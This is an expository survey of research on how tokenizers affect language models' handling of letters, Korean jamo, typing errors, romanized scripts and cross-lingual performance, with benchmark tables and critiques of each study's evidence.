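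They also tested a remedy closer to prompting, which leaves the weights unchanged. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model received ten solved examples before each question. It scored 83.9% on the word puzzles with default cuts throughout, and 70.3% when the question was cut randomly. Cutting the examples randomly too raised the score to 81.7%, recovering 84% of the loss. On six general benchmarks, this recovered between 15% and 64% of the loss, but these figures are less certain because the original losses were only about two to seven points. The examples evidently helped the model read the unfamiliar tokens, but a user who can only type text couldn't have supplied them in that form.

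## Letters and parts of letters inside tokens

Splitting a word into single characters gives the model the word's letters, which the default segmentation usually doesn't do. If a tokenizer splits "strawberry" into "straw" and "berry", the model looks up two vectors, neither of which explicitly lists the letters. To count the r's, the model must have learned from its training text that "straw" contains one and "berry" contains two.

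### How a model learns to spell

Models learn a fair amount of spelling this way. In *Models In a Spelling Bee*, Itzhak and Levy (2021) found that the vectors of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, another early model, held enough information to spell up to a third of the vocabulary.

Sato and Sasano (2026), in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, studied where this knowledge comes from. They trained small models on ordinary and altered text, then trained a classifier to tell from a token's vector whether the token contains a given letter. Guessing would score 50%. With ordinary web text, the classifier scored 66.7% overall, 80.4% on tokens of up to three characters, and 62.3% on tokens of seven or more. When they replaced every vocabulary entry with a fixed random string, so that related words no longer looked alike, the score fell to 53.8%. Much of the knowledge therefore comes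 from links between spelling and meaning.

The network can also learn something about which letters tokens contain from the traces that the tokenizer's merge rules leave in the token sequence. In the miniature tokenizer trained on "hug" and "pug", for example, u and g always merge, so the token u never comes directly before the token g within a word. Because of such patterns, the classifier still scored 58.2% when Sato and Sasano replaced the letters of the training text at random.

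A model may know a word's letters and still answer questions about them wrongly. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked models with two to nine billion parameters how often a letter occurs in a word, and took the next token as the answer. The right answer was always 1, 2 or 3, and the models scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. Yet simple classifiers could read letter counts from the models' early and middle layers, and a few components near the output made the right answer less likely.

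Adding spelling information to token vectors solves only part of the problem. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that this improved letter counting by 14.8% and identifying the letter at a given position in a word by 5.9%. Accuracy at reversing words stayed at 0% because the model kept writing them forwards.

### The argument that tokens limit reasoning

Chain-of-thought prompting asks a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. For "strawberry", the model can write each letter as a separate token and then count the r's. GPT-3.5 similarly added more accurately after rewriting the numbers with commas. The model still has to know the spelling to write the letters correctly.

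Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Tokenization Constraints in LLMs*, argue that the tokenizer limits what such reasoning can achieve. They begin by arguing that a model that answers immediately can't count in arbitrarily long strings, because counting takes more sequential steps as the string grows and a transformer has a fixed number of layers. This claim is too strong, because the class of circuits in which they place these models, TC⁰, can count. TC⁰ circuits have a fixed depth but may contain threshold gates, which switch on when at least k of their inputs are on. In a single row of these gates, one for each k, the number that switch on is the count. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) adds that the count for a word is the sum of the counts for its tokens, which a model could store in a finite table. Neither point shows that training produces such a circuit or table, but the fixed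 number of layers doesn't rule one out.

The next premise is that written reasoning provides the missing steps, since the model can read what it has written. With unlimited space and no copying errors, the model could in theory carry out any computation.

Zhang and colleagues then identify two ways in which tokens can spoil this. First, if a token's vector doesn't reveal how many r's the token contains, the reasoning starts from bad information. That is correct, but the evidence above suggests that vectors contain a good deal about spelling. Second, they argue that a model can't write down an intermediate result that its vocabulary can't express. This matters little for English letters, because almost every current vocabulary includes them individually.

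Their experiments do show a large effect in GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. It counted one letter in random strings of a's and b's, without access to tools:

| Input | 10–20 letters: immediate answer | 10–20 letters: with reasoning | 30–40 letters: immediate answer | 30–40 letters: with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain string | 30.1% | 45.7% | 6.4% | 2.0% |
| One letter per token | 50.7% | 96.8% | 7.9% | 56.1% |

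Reasoning helped far more when separators gave each letter its own token. On long plain strings, reasoning made the results worse, and all the errors on plain strings were undercounts. But adding separators re-encodes the input, so the experiment doesn't rule out that some instruction could have done as well. Random strings are also a harsh test, because a model has probably seen few texts that spell out a token like "abaa".

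### Newer models on English letters

*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, including Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4. Four of the tasks were counting the characters in a string, checking whether it contains a given letter, recognizing palindromes and picking the longest of several strings. With four solved examples in the prompt, models with at least 27 billion parameters scored 90% or higher in 25 of 32 combinations of task and model setting.

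Hidden letters still cause some errors. For instance, Gemma 4 received "undeclared" as unde·cl·ared and counted 11 letters instead of ten. Without solved examples or reasoning, accuracy at counting the characters in English words fell from 97.7% for words of one token to 46.2% for words of six or more. With reasoning, it fell from 100% to 75%. Words with more tokens are also longer, though, so these figures don't isolate the tokenizer's effect.

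Random strings average 1.9 characters per token, compared with 3.2 for English words of the same length, so less of their spelling is hidden. Across the benchmark, models' scores on random strings and words differed significantly in 25 of 197 comparisons, and the random strings were easier in 23 of those. This direction fits the argument of Zhang and colleagues, but for most models and tasks the difference was too small to detect.

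Turning reasoning on lowered Qwen3.6-27B's score on palindromes from 95.2% to 88.6% with four solved examples, but raised it from 91.9% to 95.5% with none. It made almost no difference to Gemma 4's scores on the four easier tasks.

Two tasks remained hard. One was finding the fewest single-character edits needed to turn one string into another. The smaller gpt-oss model scored 89.0%, and no other model exceeded 43.0%. The other was extracting the text between two character positions in a document of 200 to 500 words, and the best score was 6.75%. To find character 1,500, a model has to add up the lengths of hundreds of tokens without a mistake. The test doesn't show whether the models failed because they didn't know those lengths or because they lost count.

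### Other scripts and smaller parts

Edman, Schmid and Fraser (2025), in *EXECUTE*, compared letter and word tasks in eight languages, using models of up to 70 billion parameters that are now old. Their most revealing results come from Llama 3.3, which they also tested on English text cut into single bytes and on English with each Latin letter replaced by an Amharic character:

| Task | English | English, single bytes | English in Amharic characters | Amharic |
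|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spell a word | 99.5% | 85.0% | 100.0% | 96.3% |
| Insert a letter | 13.5% | 20.9% | 98.6% | 97.8% |
| Swap two letters | 12.7% | 29.0% | 98.3% | 93.7% |
| Average of 12 tasks | 75.2% | 39.4% | 98.0% | 96.4% |

Llama 3.3 could spell English words almost perfectly but could rarely swap two of their letters. It could also join separate letters into a word almost perfectly, so prompting it to spell the word, swap the letters and join them again might have fixed many of these errors.

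The Amharic scores are surprising because Llama 3.3 knows little Amharic and its tokenizer breaks most Amharic characters into bytes. Edman and colleagues suggest that knowing a language makes the task harder, because the model tends to write real words when the task calls for nonsense such as "rhete". Separating the letters isn't enough on its own. Splitting English into single-byte tokens improved the letter edits but ruined performance on most of the word tasks, probably because the model had hardly ever seen English in that form.

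In some scripts, characters also have parts. The Chinese character 晚 ("evening") consists of 日 ("sun") beside 免 ("avoid"). When Edman and colleagues tested whether models could split characters correctly, the best score was 16.4% for Chinese characters and 66.4% for Korean syllables. Korean is more regular, since every syllable combines letters from three short lists. For Chinese, *When does text encoding matter for language modeling?* (2026) reduces 20,902 characters to 3,006 symbols by splitting each one once, and a model has to memorize most of those splits individually.

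Smaller tokens can't reveal the letters inside a Korean syllable. Splitting "straw" into single characters exposes its letters, but splitting the syllable 한 (*han*) into bytes gives ED, 95 and 9C, none of which stands for *h*, *a* or *n*. To identify the letters, the model must have learned how the syllable breaks down, or someone must split it into letters before tokenization.

### Korean ciphers

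*NOLLI* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on logic puzzles in English and Korean. For eight kinds of puzzle, such as Sudoku, the two versions differed only in language, and the models scored nearly the same on both. Among the 12 models that scored above 3% overall, the gap ranged from 2.7 percentage points in favour of Korean to 5.0 in favour of English. The models could evidently read Korean instructions and reason about them.

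The English and Korean ciphers gave very different results. In English, a model decrypts a string of letters by following a stated procedure. In Korean, it has to split syllables into jamo, the individual Korean letters, change some of them according to their position in a list, and build new syllables. A separate puzzle, Jamo Composition, tests splitting, shifting and rebuilding without a cipher.

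| Model | Reasoning setting | English cipher | Korean cipher | Jamo Composition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | medium | 95.3% | 93.7% | 87.3% |
| Opus 4.8 | medium | 93.0% | 69.3% | 47.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | medium | 84.7% | 63.0% | 57.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | no control available | 74.3% | 5.7% | 17.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | on | 66.3% | 8.7% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | off | 65.0% | 26.7% | 46.3% |
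| gpt-oss-120b | medium | 55.7% | 0.7% | 8.7% |

The gaps between the two ciphers don't measure the effect of the script alone, because the tasks differ in other ways. The English puzzles apply one or two layers of encryption, while a sample Korean puzzle applies six operations in a row. Korean answers should be easier to guess, because they are compound nouns or follow a fixed template, while many English answers are random letters. Choi and colleagues also used Gemini 3 Flash to tune the difficulty of each version separately, and it scored 51.0% in English and 54.7% in Korean. DeepSeek's 69-point gap therefore means that its Korean score is much lower than we would expect from its English score if it performed like Gemini 3 Flash.

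A smaller experiment locates the difficulty more precisely. Choi and colleagues took 150 Jamo Composition puzzles and gave the models either the whole task or only part of it. The examples here move the first consonant of 한 one place along the list, from the last consonant (ㅎ) back round to the first (ㄱ):

| Steps required | Example | Average accuracy, 12 models |
|---|---|---|
| Shift only | ㅎ, ㅏ, ㄴ → ㄱ, ㅏ, ㄴ | 97.9% |
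| Split, then shift | 한 → ㄱ, ㅏ, ㄴ | 26.7% |
| Shift, then rebuild | ㅎ, ㅏ, ㄴ → 간 | 28.2% |
| All three | 한 → 간 | 21.9% |

The models could shift letters almost perfectly, so most of the errors came from converting between syllables and letters. This held for every model, and it is much stronger evidence than the cipher gap because the puzzles were otherwise the same. It doesn't explain why the conversion is hard. Another puzzle required the models to work out which digit each jamo stands for and then find the value of a word such as 얼굴 ("face"), which means splitting two syllables into six letters. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 56.0% on these, so it can often split common syllables. The ciphers and Jamo Composition also use rare syllables such as 뙨 and 딓. Many vocabularies probably have no token for these, and few texts spell them out.

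Small error rates per syllable compound over a long cipher. If a model converts each syllable correctly 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets all eight syllables of a text right 66% of the time (0.95⁸). At 70% per syllable, that falls to 6%. GPT-5.5's wrong answers were close, with a similarity of 0.85 to the correct letters on a scale where unrelated Korean texts score 0.16. Those of gpt-oss-120b were no closer than unrelated text, so its failures involve much more than an occasional wrong syllable.

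OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since this test, but there seem to be no published NOLLI results for them.

### Korean typing errors

Korean keyboards have a key for each jamo, so a typing error can change or break up a syllable. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, Lee and Lee (2026) added such errors to KMMLU, a set of 35,030 multiple-choice questions from Korean exams. They changed between 5% and 25% of the syllables in each question and left the answer options unchanged. With 25% changed, accuracy fell by up to 10 percentage points.

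Larger models were not clearly more robust. The 7.8-billion-parameter version of EXAONE 3.5, a Korean model, lost more accuracy than the 2.4-billion version when letters changed places. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters also lost accuracy. Missing spaces make up a large share of real typing errors but did little harm to any model, so everyday typing errors should reduce accuracy by less than the headline figure.

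Warning the models about typing errors changed their accuracy on affected questions by about one point at most, in either direction. Asking them to reason step by step helped more, but it also raised their scores on clean questions. For letters that changed places, averaged over all error rates, the results were:

| Model | Immediate answer: clean → errors | Loss | With reasoning: clean → errors | Loss |
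|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXAONE 3.5, 2.4B | 41.9% → 38.4% | 3.5 | 45.2% → 41.1% | 4.1 |
| EXAONE 3.5, 7.8B | 47.2% → 41.4% | 5.8 | 49.7% → 44.8% | 4.9 |
| A.X 3.1 Light | 49.5% → 46.2% | 3.3 | 57.1% → 52.1% | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 50.5% → 46.4% | 4.1 | 53.7% → 47.5% | 6.2 |

Reasoning improved these models' exam scores but didn't make most of them less sensitive to typing errors. With reasoning, A.X 3.1 Light did better on questions with errors than it had on clean ones without reasoning, but its clean score rose even more, so the errors lowered its score by 5.0 points instead of 3.3. The loss shrank only in the larger EXAONE model, by about 16%. Reasoning did repair the input in individual cases. For example, Qwen3-4B rewrote one badly broken question in normal Korean before answering it correctly.

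Normalization can restore decomposed text exactly, but it can't reliably undo typing errors. Dropping the final consonant from the first syllable of 감기 (*gamgi*, "a cold") leaves 가기 (*gagi*, "going"), and only the context shows that anything is missing. Even a perfect reader would sometimes guess wrong, so the tokenizer doesn't cause all of the harm. Lost information can't explain all of it either, because swapping letters, which removes none of them, did about as much harm as dropping final consonants.

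### Letting the model run code

A short program can split Korean syllables without error by reversing Unicode's composition formula. In Python, `unicodedata.normalize("NFD", "한")` does this. Rebuilding a syllable takes a little more care because Unicode has separate code points for jamo shown on their own, and NFC doesn't combine those.

A model that can run code doesn't need to have learned which letters 한 contains. It only has to copy the syllable into a program, which receives the exact characters. The same approach works for counting letters, reversing words and finding the 1,500th character in a document. A model that fails the Korean cipher by itself could therefore solve it with a few lines of Python. Larni and colleagues recommend such programs for the two tasks on which their models did worst, but did not test the programs. Zhang and colleagues turned tools off, and Choi and colleagues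 describe no tool use, so these studies don't show how often a model would use the right program and copy the text correctly.

Code helps less with typing errors because no formula recovers a missing letter. Lee and Lee first ran the questions through a Korean correction model, which changed accuracy by between −2.2 and +0.5 points, depending on the kind of error.

### Which limits reasoning has lifted

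Letters hidden inside tokens are no longer much of an obstacle for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, which solved more than 90% of the English ciphers, including many with random letters that they couldn't have guessed. Open models of around 30 billion parameters can handle short English strings, often without reasoning. Only GPT-5.5 comes close to its English score on the parts of Korean syllables. Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved most of the Korean ciphers, but both scored more than 20 points lower than they did in English.

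It is unclear how much of this success is due to reasoning, because Choi and colleagues did not run the same models with reasoning on and off. Reasoning was clearly not sufficient, since gpt-oss-120b solved only 0.7% of the Korean ciphers with it and Gemma 4 solved 8.7%. Qwen3.5-397B solved 26.7% with its reasoning mode off, though it could still write out steps in its answer. The most likely explanation is that written steps help once a model can convert single syllables reliably, which gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 can't yet do. These two models might still solve the cipher if the prompt included the numbered lists of jamo and the formula for splitting a syllable, so their low scores don't establish that the tokenizer limits how well they can do.

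## Is the tokenizer the cause?

A model whose tokenizer splits Korean syllables badly was probably also trained on much less Korean than English. The same is true of most languages that tokenizers split into many small pieces, because a language with little text in the tokenizer's training sample usually has little in the model's training corpus too. A low score in such a language could have several causes, including the tokenizer.

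### Rival explanations

| Explanation | How it would lower the score | What would isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Data quantity | The model has read too little in the language | Same tokenizer, more text |
| Data quality | Much of the text is repetitive, badly scanned or machine-translated | Same amount of text, better sources |
| Morphology | Words take many forms, so the model meets each form less often | Languages with equal data and similar tokenization |
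| Translated test items | The translation makes some questions odd or wrong | Questions that people wrote in each language |
| Script | The model has mostly read the language in another script | Same language and content in both scripts |
| Tokenizer | The tokens are unfamiliar, too many, or missing information | Same training, different tokenizer |

The amount of training data is hard to compare fairly across languages. A gigabyte of Hindi contains less writing than a gigabyte of English because each Devanagari character takes three bytes. *Why Do Language Models Perform Worse for Morphologically Complex Languages?* (Arnett and Bergen, 2024) adjusts for such differences and attributes much of the performance gap between languages to training set size rather than morphology.

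The tokenizer can also cause a shortage of training data. Developers often set a training budget in tokens, and with Qwen 3's tokenizer, ten billion tokens hold about 7.9 billion English words but only about 0.8 billion Kannada words. A model trained on equal numbers of tokens in both languages would be trained on far less Kannada text. It might then really lack the knowledge needed for a Kannada test, and rewriting the questions wouldn't supply it.

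### Fourteen models with different tokenizers

*TokSuite* comes closest to isolating the tokenizer. It compares fourteen models of about one billion parameters, trained with the same architecture, text sources and number of training steps. The starting weights also matched, and any token that two vocabularies shared began with the same vector in both models. The tokenizers came from existing models, and their vocabularies ranged from 259 entries, for plain bytes, to more than 250,000. Each new model is named after its tokenizer, so "Llama 3.2" in this experiment means the model trained with that tokenizer, not Meta's own model.

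Each model was trained on about 100 billion tokens, 40 billion in English and 15 billion each in Chinese, Farsi, Italian and Turkish. The main part of the test has 40 easy questions, such as what the capital of France is. Native speakers translated them into the other four languages and then altered them as real users might, for example by adding typing errors or using a different keyboard. Including smaller sets on mathematics and science, the test has about 5,000 items. A model's answer is the option it gives the highest probability, after an adjustment for length, so the models don't write any text.

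The researchers measured the harm from each alteration as a relative drop:

(accuracy on normal questions − accuracy on altered questions) / accuracy on normal questions.

A fall from 80% to 60% is therefore a drop of 0.25. Typing errors and similar noise caused an average drop of 0.15 in English and 0.21 in the other languages. Optional marks caused a drop of 0.44, and styled characters, such as Fraktur or circled letters, caused a drop of 0.53. The models averaged 95% on normal English questions, so falling to the 25% expected from guessing among four options would be a drop of 0.74.

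XGLM's tokenizer largely avoided the loss on styled characters. It applies NFKC, which turns most of these characters into plain letters, and its drop was 0.11, compared with 0.51 to 0.61 for the other thirteen. Part of the remaining drop came from enclosed letters such as ⒫, which NFKC turns into the three characters (p). XGLM did worse on average than any other model on changes that NFKC doesn't undo, such as upside-down or hyphenated text.

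This is strong evidence that a tokenizer can cause a loss, because the difference is large and its mechanism is known. Applying NFKC to a question before giving it to a model is a simple remedy, provided that the question doesn't depend on the distinctions NFKC erases.

### Farsi with marks, in Latin letters and from an Arabic keyboard

The figure of 0.44 for optional marks combines two different alterations. One adds vowel marks to Farsi, which readers normally do without, and caused a drop of 0.41. The other writes Chinese in Pinyin, its Latin spelling, with tone marks, and caused a drop of 0.49. The results for Farsi include two further changes of encoding, romanization and typing on an Arabic keyboard, which lacks some Persian letters and has different code points for others:

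| Tokenizer | Tokens per word | Normal accuracy | Drop: vowel marks | Drop: Latin letters | Drop: Arabic keyboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByT5 (bytes) | 7.72 | 78% | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| TokenMonster | 7.74 | 70% | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| GPT-2 | 4.91 | 78% | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| Qwen 3 | 2.45 | 85% | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1.94 | 75% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Gemma 2 | 1.83 | 75% | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
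| Multilingual BERT | 1.53 | 80% | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| XGLM | 1.36 | 80% | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Average of all 14 | 3.3 | 78% | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.43 |

Comparing the columns for tokens per word and normal accuracy helps separate the effect of tokenization from that of data. Every model trained on about the same number of Farsi tokens, yet tokens per word varied more than fivefold with little visible effect on accuracy. At these rates, 15 billion tokens hold about 11 billion Farsi words for XGLM and fewer than 2 billion for ByT5, but the two models scored 80% and 78%. However, the questions were easy, and the researchers chose them because most of the models could answer them. On harder tests of reading and reasoning in several languages, the models barely beat guessing, so the experiment can't show whether splitting words into more tokens would hurt performance on harder tasks.

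ByT5 also helps explain the drop from vowel marks. Its tokenizer has no learned vocabulary, so marks can't break a familiar token into unfamiliar pieces and only add bytes between the usual ones. If broken tokens were the main problem, ByT5 should have lost much less than the others, but its drop of 0.42 was about average. The likelier cause is that Farsi with vowel marks was rare in the models' training data. Changes that people often make caused smaller drops, averaging 0.16 for Turkish typed on an English keyboard, which turns ş into s, and 0.10 for wrong accents in Italian.

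Using bytes as tokens had some advantages. ByT5 had the smallest drop on English spelling and grammar errors, 0.04, and tied for the smallest on noise in other languages. A typing error changes only one or two of its tokens. But styled letters have quite different bytes from plain ones, and ByT5's drop on styled letters equaled the average, 0.53. Newer models that work on bytes but learn to group them didn't do better. BLT-1B, for example, had drops of 0.49 on optional marks and 0.61 on styled characters, but it was trained differently, so the comparison is loose.

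### The tokenizer's share of the loss

TokenMonster had the lowest average drop of the fourteen tokenizers, 0.17, and *TokSuite* presents it as the most robust. It also had the lowest accuracy on normal questions, 76%, so it had fewer correct answers to lose. Multiplying the averages gives a rough accuracy of 63% on altered questions, compared with 64% for Llama 3.2, whose average drop was 0.26. A change that makes a model worse can even improve its relative drop. When the researchers converted the Gemma 2 model's output into probabilities for single bytes, its average drop shrank from 0.26 to 0.17, but its accuracy on normal questions fell from 86% to 65%.

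The other thirteen tokenizers had average drops between 0.22 and 0.27. Chance accounts for much of that spread. When the researchers trained the Llama 3.2 model from three sets of starting weights, its average drop ranged from 0.24 to 0.27, and its drop on optional marks from 0.44 to 0.56. With 40 questions per language, one answer changes accuracy by 2.5 points. The ranking of most tokenizers is therefore uncertain, although XGLM's advantage on styled characters is far too large to be chance.

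*TokSuite* concludes that tokenizer design matters more for robustness than model size, training time or data. The evidence on size is fairly good. Versions of Llama 3.2 with 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters had average drops of 0.26, 0.26 and 0.22, even though accuracy on normal questions rose from 78% to 93%. The largest model did better with noise but no better with optional marks or styled characters.

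The claim about training is much weaker. The researchers also tested public models that share tokenizers with their own but were trained for far longer. Google's Gemma 2 with two billion parameters had an average drop of 0.17, compared with 0.26 for the *TokSuite* model with the same tokenizer. Alibaba's Qwen 3 had a drop of 0.17 with 1.7 billion parameters and 0.11 with eight billion, compared with 0.26 for the matching *TokSuite* model. These differences are as large as the whole range among the fourteen tokenizers. Training didn't remove every weakness, since the eight-billion Qwen model still had drops of 0.32 on optional marks and 0.30 on styled characters. The public models also differ in size and data, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the improvement came from longer training.

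The models were trained on equal numbers of tokens but different amounts of text, from 100 gigabytes for ByT5 to 477 for XGLM. To check whether this mattered, the researchers retrained four of the models on identical text, and the average drop for those four hardly changed, from 0.25 to 0.24. They didn't retrain ByT5, which had the least text. The tokenizers also differ in several ways, including vocabulary, normalization and the rules for splitting words, so the experiment rarely shows which feature is responsible.

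None of these drops proves that the tokenizer limits what a model can do. *TokSuite* tested base models and didn't try a prompt that explained the unusual encoding or gave solved examples in that encoding.

### Correlations between languages

Retraining is expensive, so most studies compare existing models. *TokLens* (Chiu, 2026) measured 24 tokenizers on Wikipedia articles in 15 languages and looked for links with test scores. No measure of tokenization significantly predicted scores on English tests across 22 models. But the tokenizers were too similar for this result to rule out an effect in English. They all kept between 58% and 73% of English words as single tokens.

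Chiu found that the share of words kept whole best predicted seven models' scores on a hard exam in eleven languages. Scores were 5.7 points higher for each standard deviation increase in this share. Fertility, the average number of tokens per word, was a much weaker predictor, and its effect wasn't statistically significant. Somide likewise found almost no correlation between extra tokens and accuracy in African languages.

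Chiu tried to rule out data quantity by adding the number of Wikipedia articles in each language to the analysis. The effect of whole words fell to 4.3 points but remained significant. But Wikipedia is only a rough guide to a model's training data. A tokenizer's vocabulary includes whole words from a language when the tokenizer was trained on a lot of text in that language, and this text often resembles the model's training data. The share of whole words may therefore predict scores partly because it measures training data better than Wikipedia does. The share also depends on morphology. Arabic attaches articles, prepositions and pronouns to its words, and most tokenizers kept fewer than 1% of Arabic words whole.

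The analysis probably overstates its certainty as well. It allows for some models being better than others overall, but not for some languages being harder for every model. If all seven models do badly in Hindi for the same reason, the analysis still treats their results as seven independent pieces of evidence.

Chiu also compared five sizes of Qwen 2.5, which share a tokenizer and a mixture of training data. For each tenfold increase in parameters, English scores rose by 34.9 points and Hindi scores by 25.8. Across the eleven languages, scores rose more with size when the tokenizer kept more words whole, with a correlation of 0.91. But Hindi has worse tokenization and probably less training data than English in all five models, so comparing sizes can't separate the two causes. Chiu describes the evidence as correlational and partly confounded with training data.

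A better comparison keeps the language fixed and changes the model. Abouzahir, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models for Arabic Medical Tasks*, gave six models 4,989 multiple-choice questions from Arabic medical exams, along with English translations. They counted tokens for five of the models:

| Model | Arabic tokens per word | Arabic accuracy | English accuracy | Gap in points |
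|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2.39 | 62.4% | 62.9% | 0.5 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 2.06 | 50.3% | 57.8% | 7.5 |
| Meditron 3 70B | 2.45 | 50.5% | 58.8% | 8.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.42 | 42.1% | 57.6% | 15.5 |
| Med42 70B | 2.42 | 33.6% | 53.2% | 19.6 |

DeepSeek and Llama split Arabic into about the same number of tokens, but DeepSeek lost almost nothing while Llama lost 15.5 points. Mistral used the fewest tokens, but its gap was much larger than DeepSeek's. Meditron, Llama and Med42 differed by only 0.03 tokens per word, yet their gaps ranged from 8.3 to 19.6 points. The number of tokens can't explain these differences. Training is the obvious alternative, since Meditron and Med42 are medical models whose specialist data is mostly English.

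The comparison has flaws that could affect the size of the gaps. Google Translate produced the English questions, so translation errors may have lowered the English scores. Abouzahir and colleagues also ran the three 70-billion-parameter models in a compressed form to fit their hardware and used DeepSeek through its developer's service. Compression might have hurt Arabic more than English, but it wouldn't explain the spread among the three compressed models.

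Splitting words into many small tokens could still matter for some questions. In the two models the researchers examined more closely, DeepSeek and Med42, accuracy fell as Arabic questions got longer but stayed fairly stable in English. But longer questions may also be harder to understand in a language a model knows less well, so this pattern doesn't show that the tokenizer is the cause either.

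### Romanized medical messages

Comparing one language written in two scripts rules out morphology as an explanation, because the grammar and vocabulary stay the same. Many speakers of Indian languages type them in Latin letters on their phones. For *Script Gap*, Khullar, Desai and colleagues (2025) collected 3,153 WhatsApp messages about pregnancy and newborn babies in English, Nepali and five Indian languages, 1,774 of them romanized. Models had to label each message as an emergency, not an emergency, or too vague to tell. The score, weighted F1, accounts for missed cases and false alarms for each label and gives common labels more weight.

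Every model did worse on romanized messages than on messages in native scripts. The gap was one to eight points for the best models and reached 24 points for some combinations of model and language. The messages in the two scripts came from different people with different problems, so Khullar and colleagues also had GPT-4o translate 453 English health prompts into both scripts. With the content held constant, models still scored an average of 5.4 points lower on romanized text.

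They then tested several remedies on the WhatsApp messages:

| Messages and method | GPT-4o: score | GPT-4o: emergencies found | Qwen3-80B: score | Qwen3-80B: emergencies found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native script, ordinary prompt | 78.5 | 60.6% | 78.2 | 65.4% |
| Romanized, ordinary prompt | 75.9 | 64.3% | 70.5 | 63.9% |
| Romanized, after GPT-4o converted them to native script | 80.1 | — | 78.0 | — |
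| Romanized, prompt to convert and then reason | 77.7 | 51.7% | 77.1 | 65.3% |
| Romanized, same prompt used only for "too vague" answers | 82.5 | 69.3% | 76.4 | 71.5% |

Converting the romanized messages back to their native scripts recovered 97% of the performance Qwen had lost on romanized text. GPT-4o did better on the converted messages than on those originally written in native script. The conversion may have tidied up spelling, or the romanized messages may have been easier apart from their script. Translating the romanized messages into English worked slightly less well than converting the script, with scores of 78.9 for GPT-4o and 77.1 for Qwen.

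GPT-4o converted these messages itself, so it could read them well enough to rewrite them. It overcame the loss in two steps with no change to its weights, so the tokenizer can't have set a ceiling on its performance on these messages as a whole. In this test, GPT-4o also converted the messages for Qwen. In the next test, Qwen converted them itself, following a prompt to rewrite each message in native script, reason and then answer. Its score rose from 70.5 to 77.1. The same prompt also raised its score on messages already in native script, to 80.3, so the gap between scripts shrank by 58%, from 7.7 points to 3.2.

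This is one of the few direct tests of whether prompting can fix an encoding problem. As a side effect, the new prompt reduced the share of emergencies GPT-4o found from 64.3% to 51.7%. Khullar and colleagues attribute the drop to the conversion, but the prompt also introduced step-by-step reasoning. In their earlier trials, a prompt with reasoning had led to fewer detected emergencies than a direct one, so the reasoning may have caused some of the drop.

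This problem didn't arise when the new prompt was used only for messages that a model had first labelled too vague. Using it this way couldn't lower the share of emergencies found, because every message first labelled an emergency kept that label. It also suited the data, since very few messages really were too vague. GPT-4o's score on native-script messages rose too, from 78.5 to 81.3, so the improvement didn't all come from handling the script.

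Khullar and colleagues also asked whether the models misunderstood the romanized messages or understood them but chose the wrong label. They had GPT-5.1 examine the written reasoning of a smaller Qwen model. In Hindi, the model had understood the message in 73% of its errors. In Kannada, it had misunderstood the message in 81% of its errors. On translated prompts that it had understood in both scripts, the model scored 74.8 in native scripts and 70.9 in Latin letters. GPT-5.1 may have misjudged some of the reasoning, but the results suggest that understanding the message is only part of the difficulty.

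These experiments don't isolate the tokenizer's effect. Khullar and colleagues didn't compare token counts, and romanized Hindi differs from Devanagari in more than its tokens. Romanized Hindi has no standard spelling, and training data probably contains less of it, especially in formal medical writing.

### Scripts inside the network

If a model understands a romanized message and still treats it differently, it may process the two scripts through partly separate parts of its network. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) looked for units that respond mainly to one or a few languages. A unit is either a single neuron or a pattern of activity that a separate program extracts from many neurons. They identified these units using sentences in their usual script, then again using romanized versions of the same sentences.

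The overlap between two sets of units is the number they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two sets of 100 units with 40 in common have an overlap of 40/160, or 0.25. The overlap between native and romanized text was usually below 0.3, and the overlap between romanized text and English was almost zero. Shuffling the words in a sentence changed the units much less. The overlap between original and shuffled text often stayed above 0.7 for languages with distinctive scripts, such as Thai and Japanese. The models therefore seem to identify a language largely by its characters and words, and they don't process romanized Hindi as if it were English.

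The separation remained in models with eight and nine billion parameters, which could translate romanized text fairly well, so an inability to read the text doesn't fully explain it. But the method selects units that are specific to a few languages, so it leaves out any unit that represents a meaning in all the languages. When Verma and colleagues replaced the activity of units specific to native-script Hindi with their average activity on English, a small Llama model switched to writing English. That suggests that many of these units control the form of the text.

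In *RomanLens*, Saji, Husain and colleagues (2025) found evidence that models represent meaning similarly across native and Latin script. They ran pairs of translation prompts, for example one about an elephant and one about the sun, and copied the model's internal state for "elephant" into the run about the sun. If the copied state carries the meaning, the model should write the word for elephant. This worked similarly whether the original word was in native or Latin script.

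Saji and colleagues also studied how models produce a word in another script. They applied the model's final output step early, at each layer, and read off the most probable tokens. When Llama 2 translated the French *porte* ("door") into Hindi, pieces of the romanized word *darwaza* appeared in its later layers before the Devanagari did, a pattern they call latent romanization. When the task was to write the answer in Latin letters, the word usually emerged one or two layers earlier than when the task was to write it in its native script.

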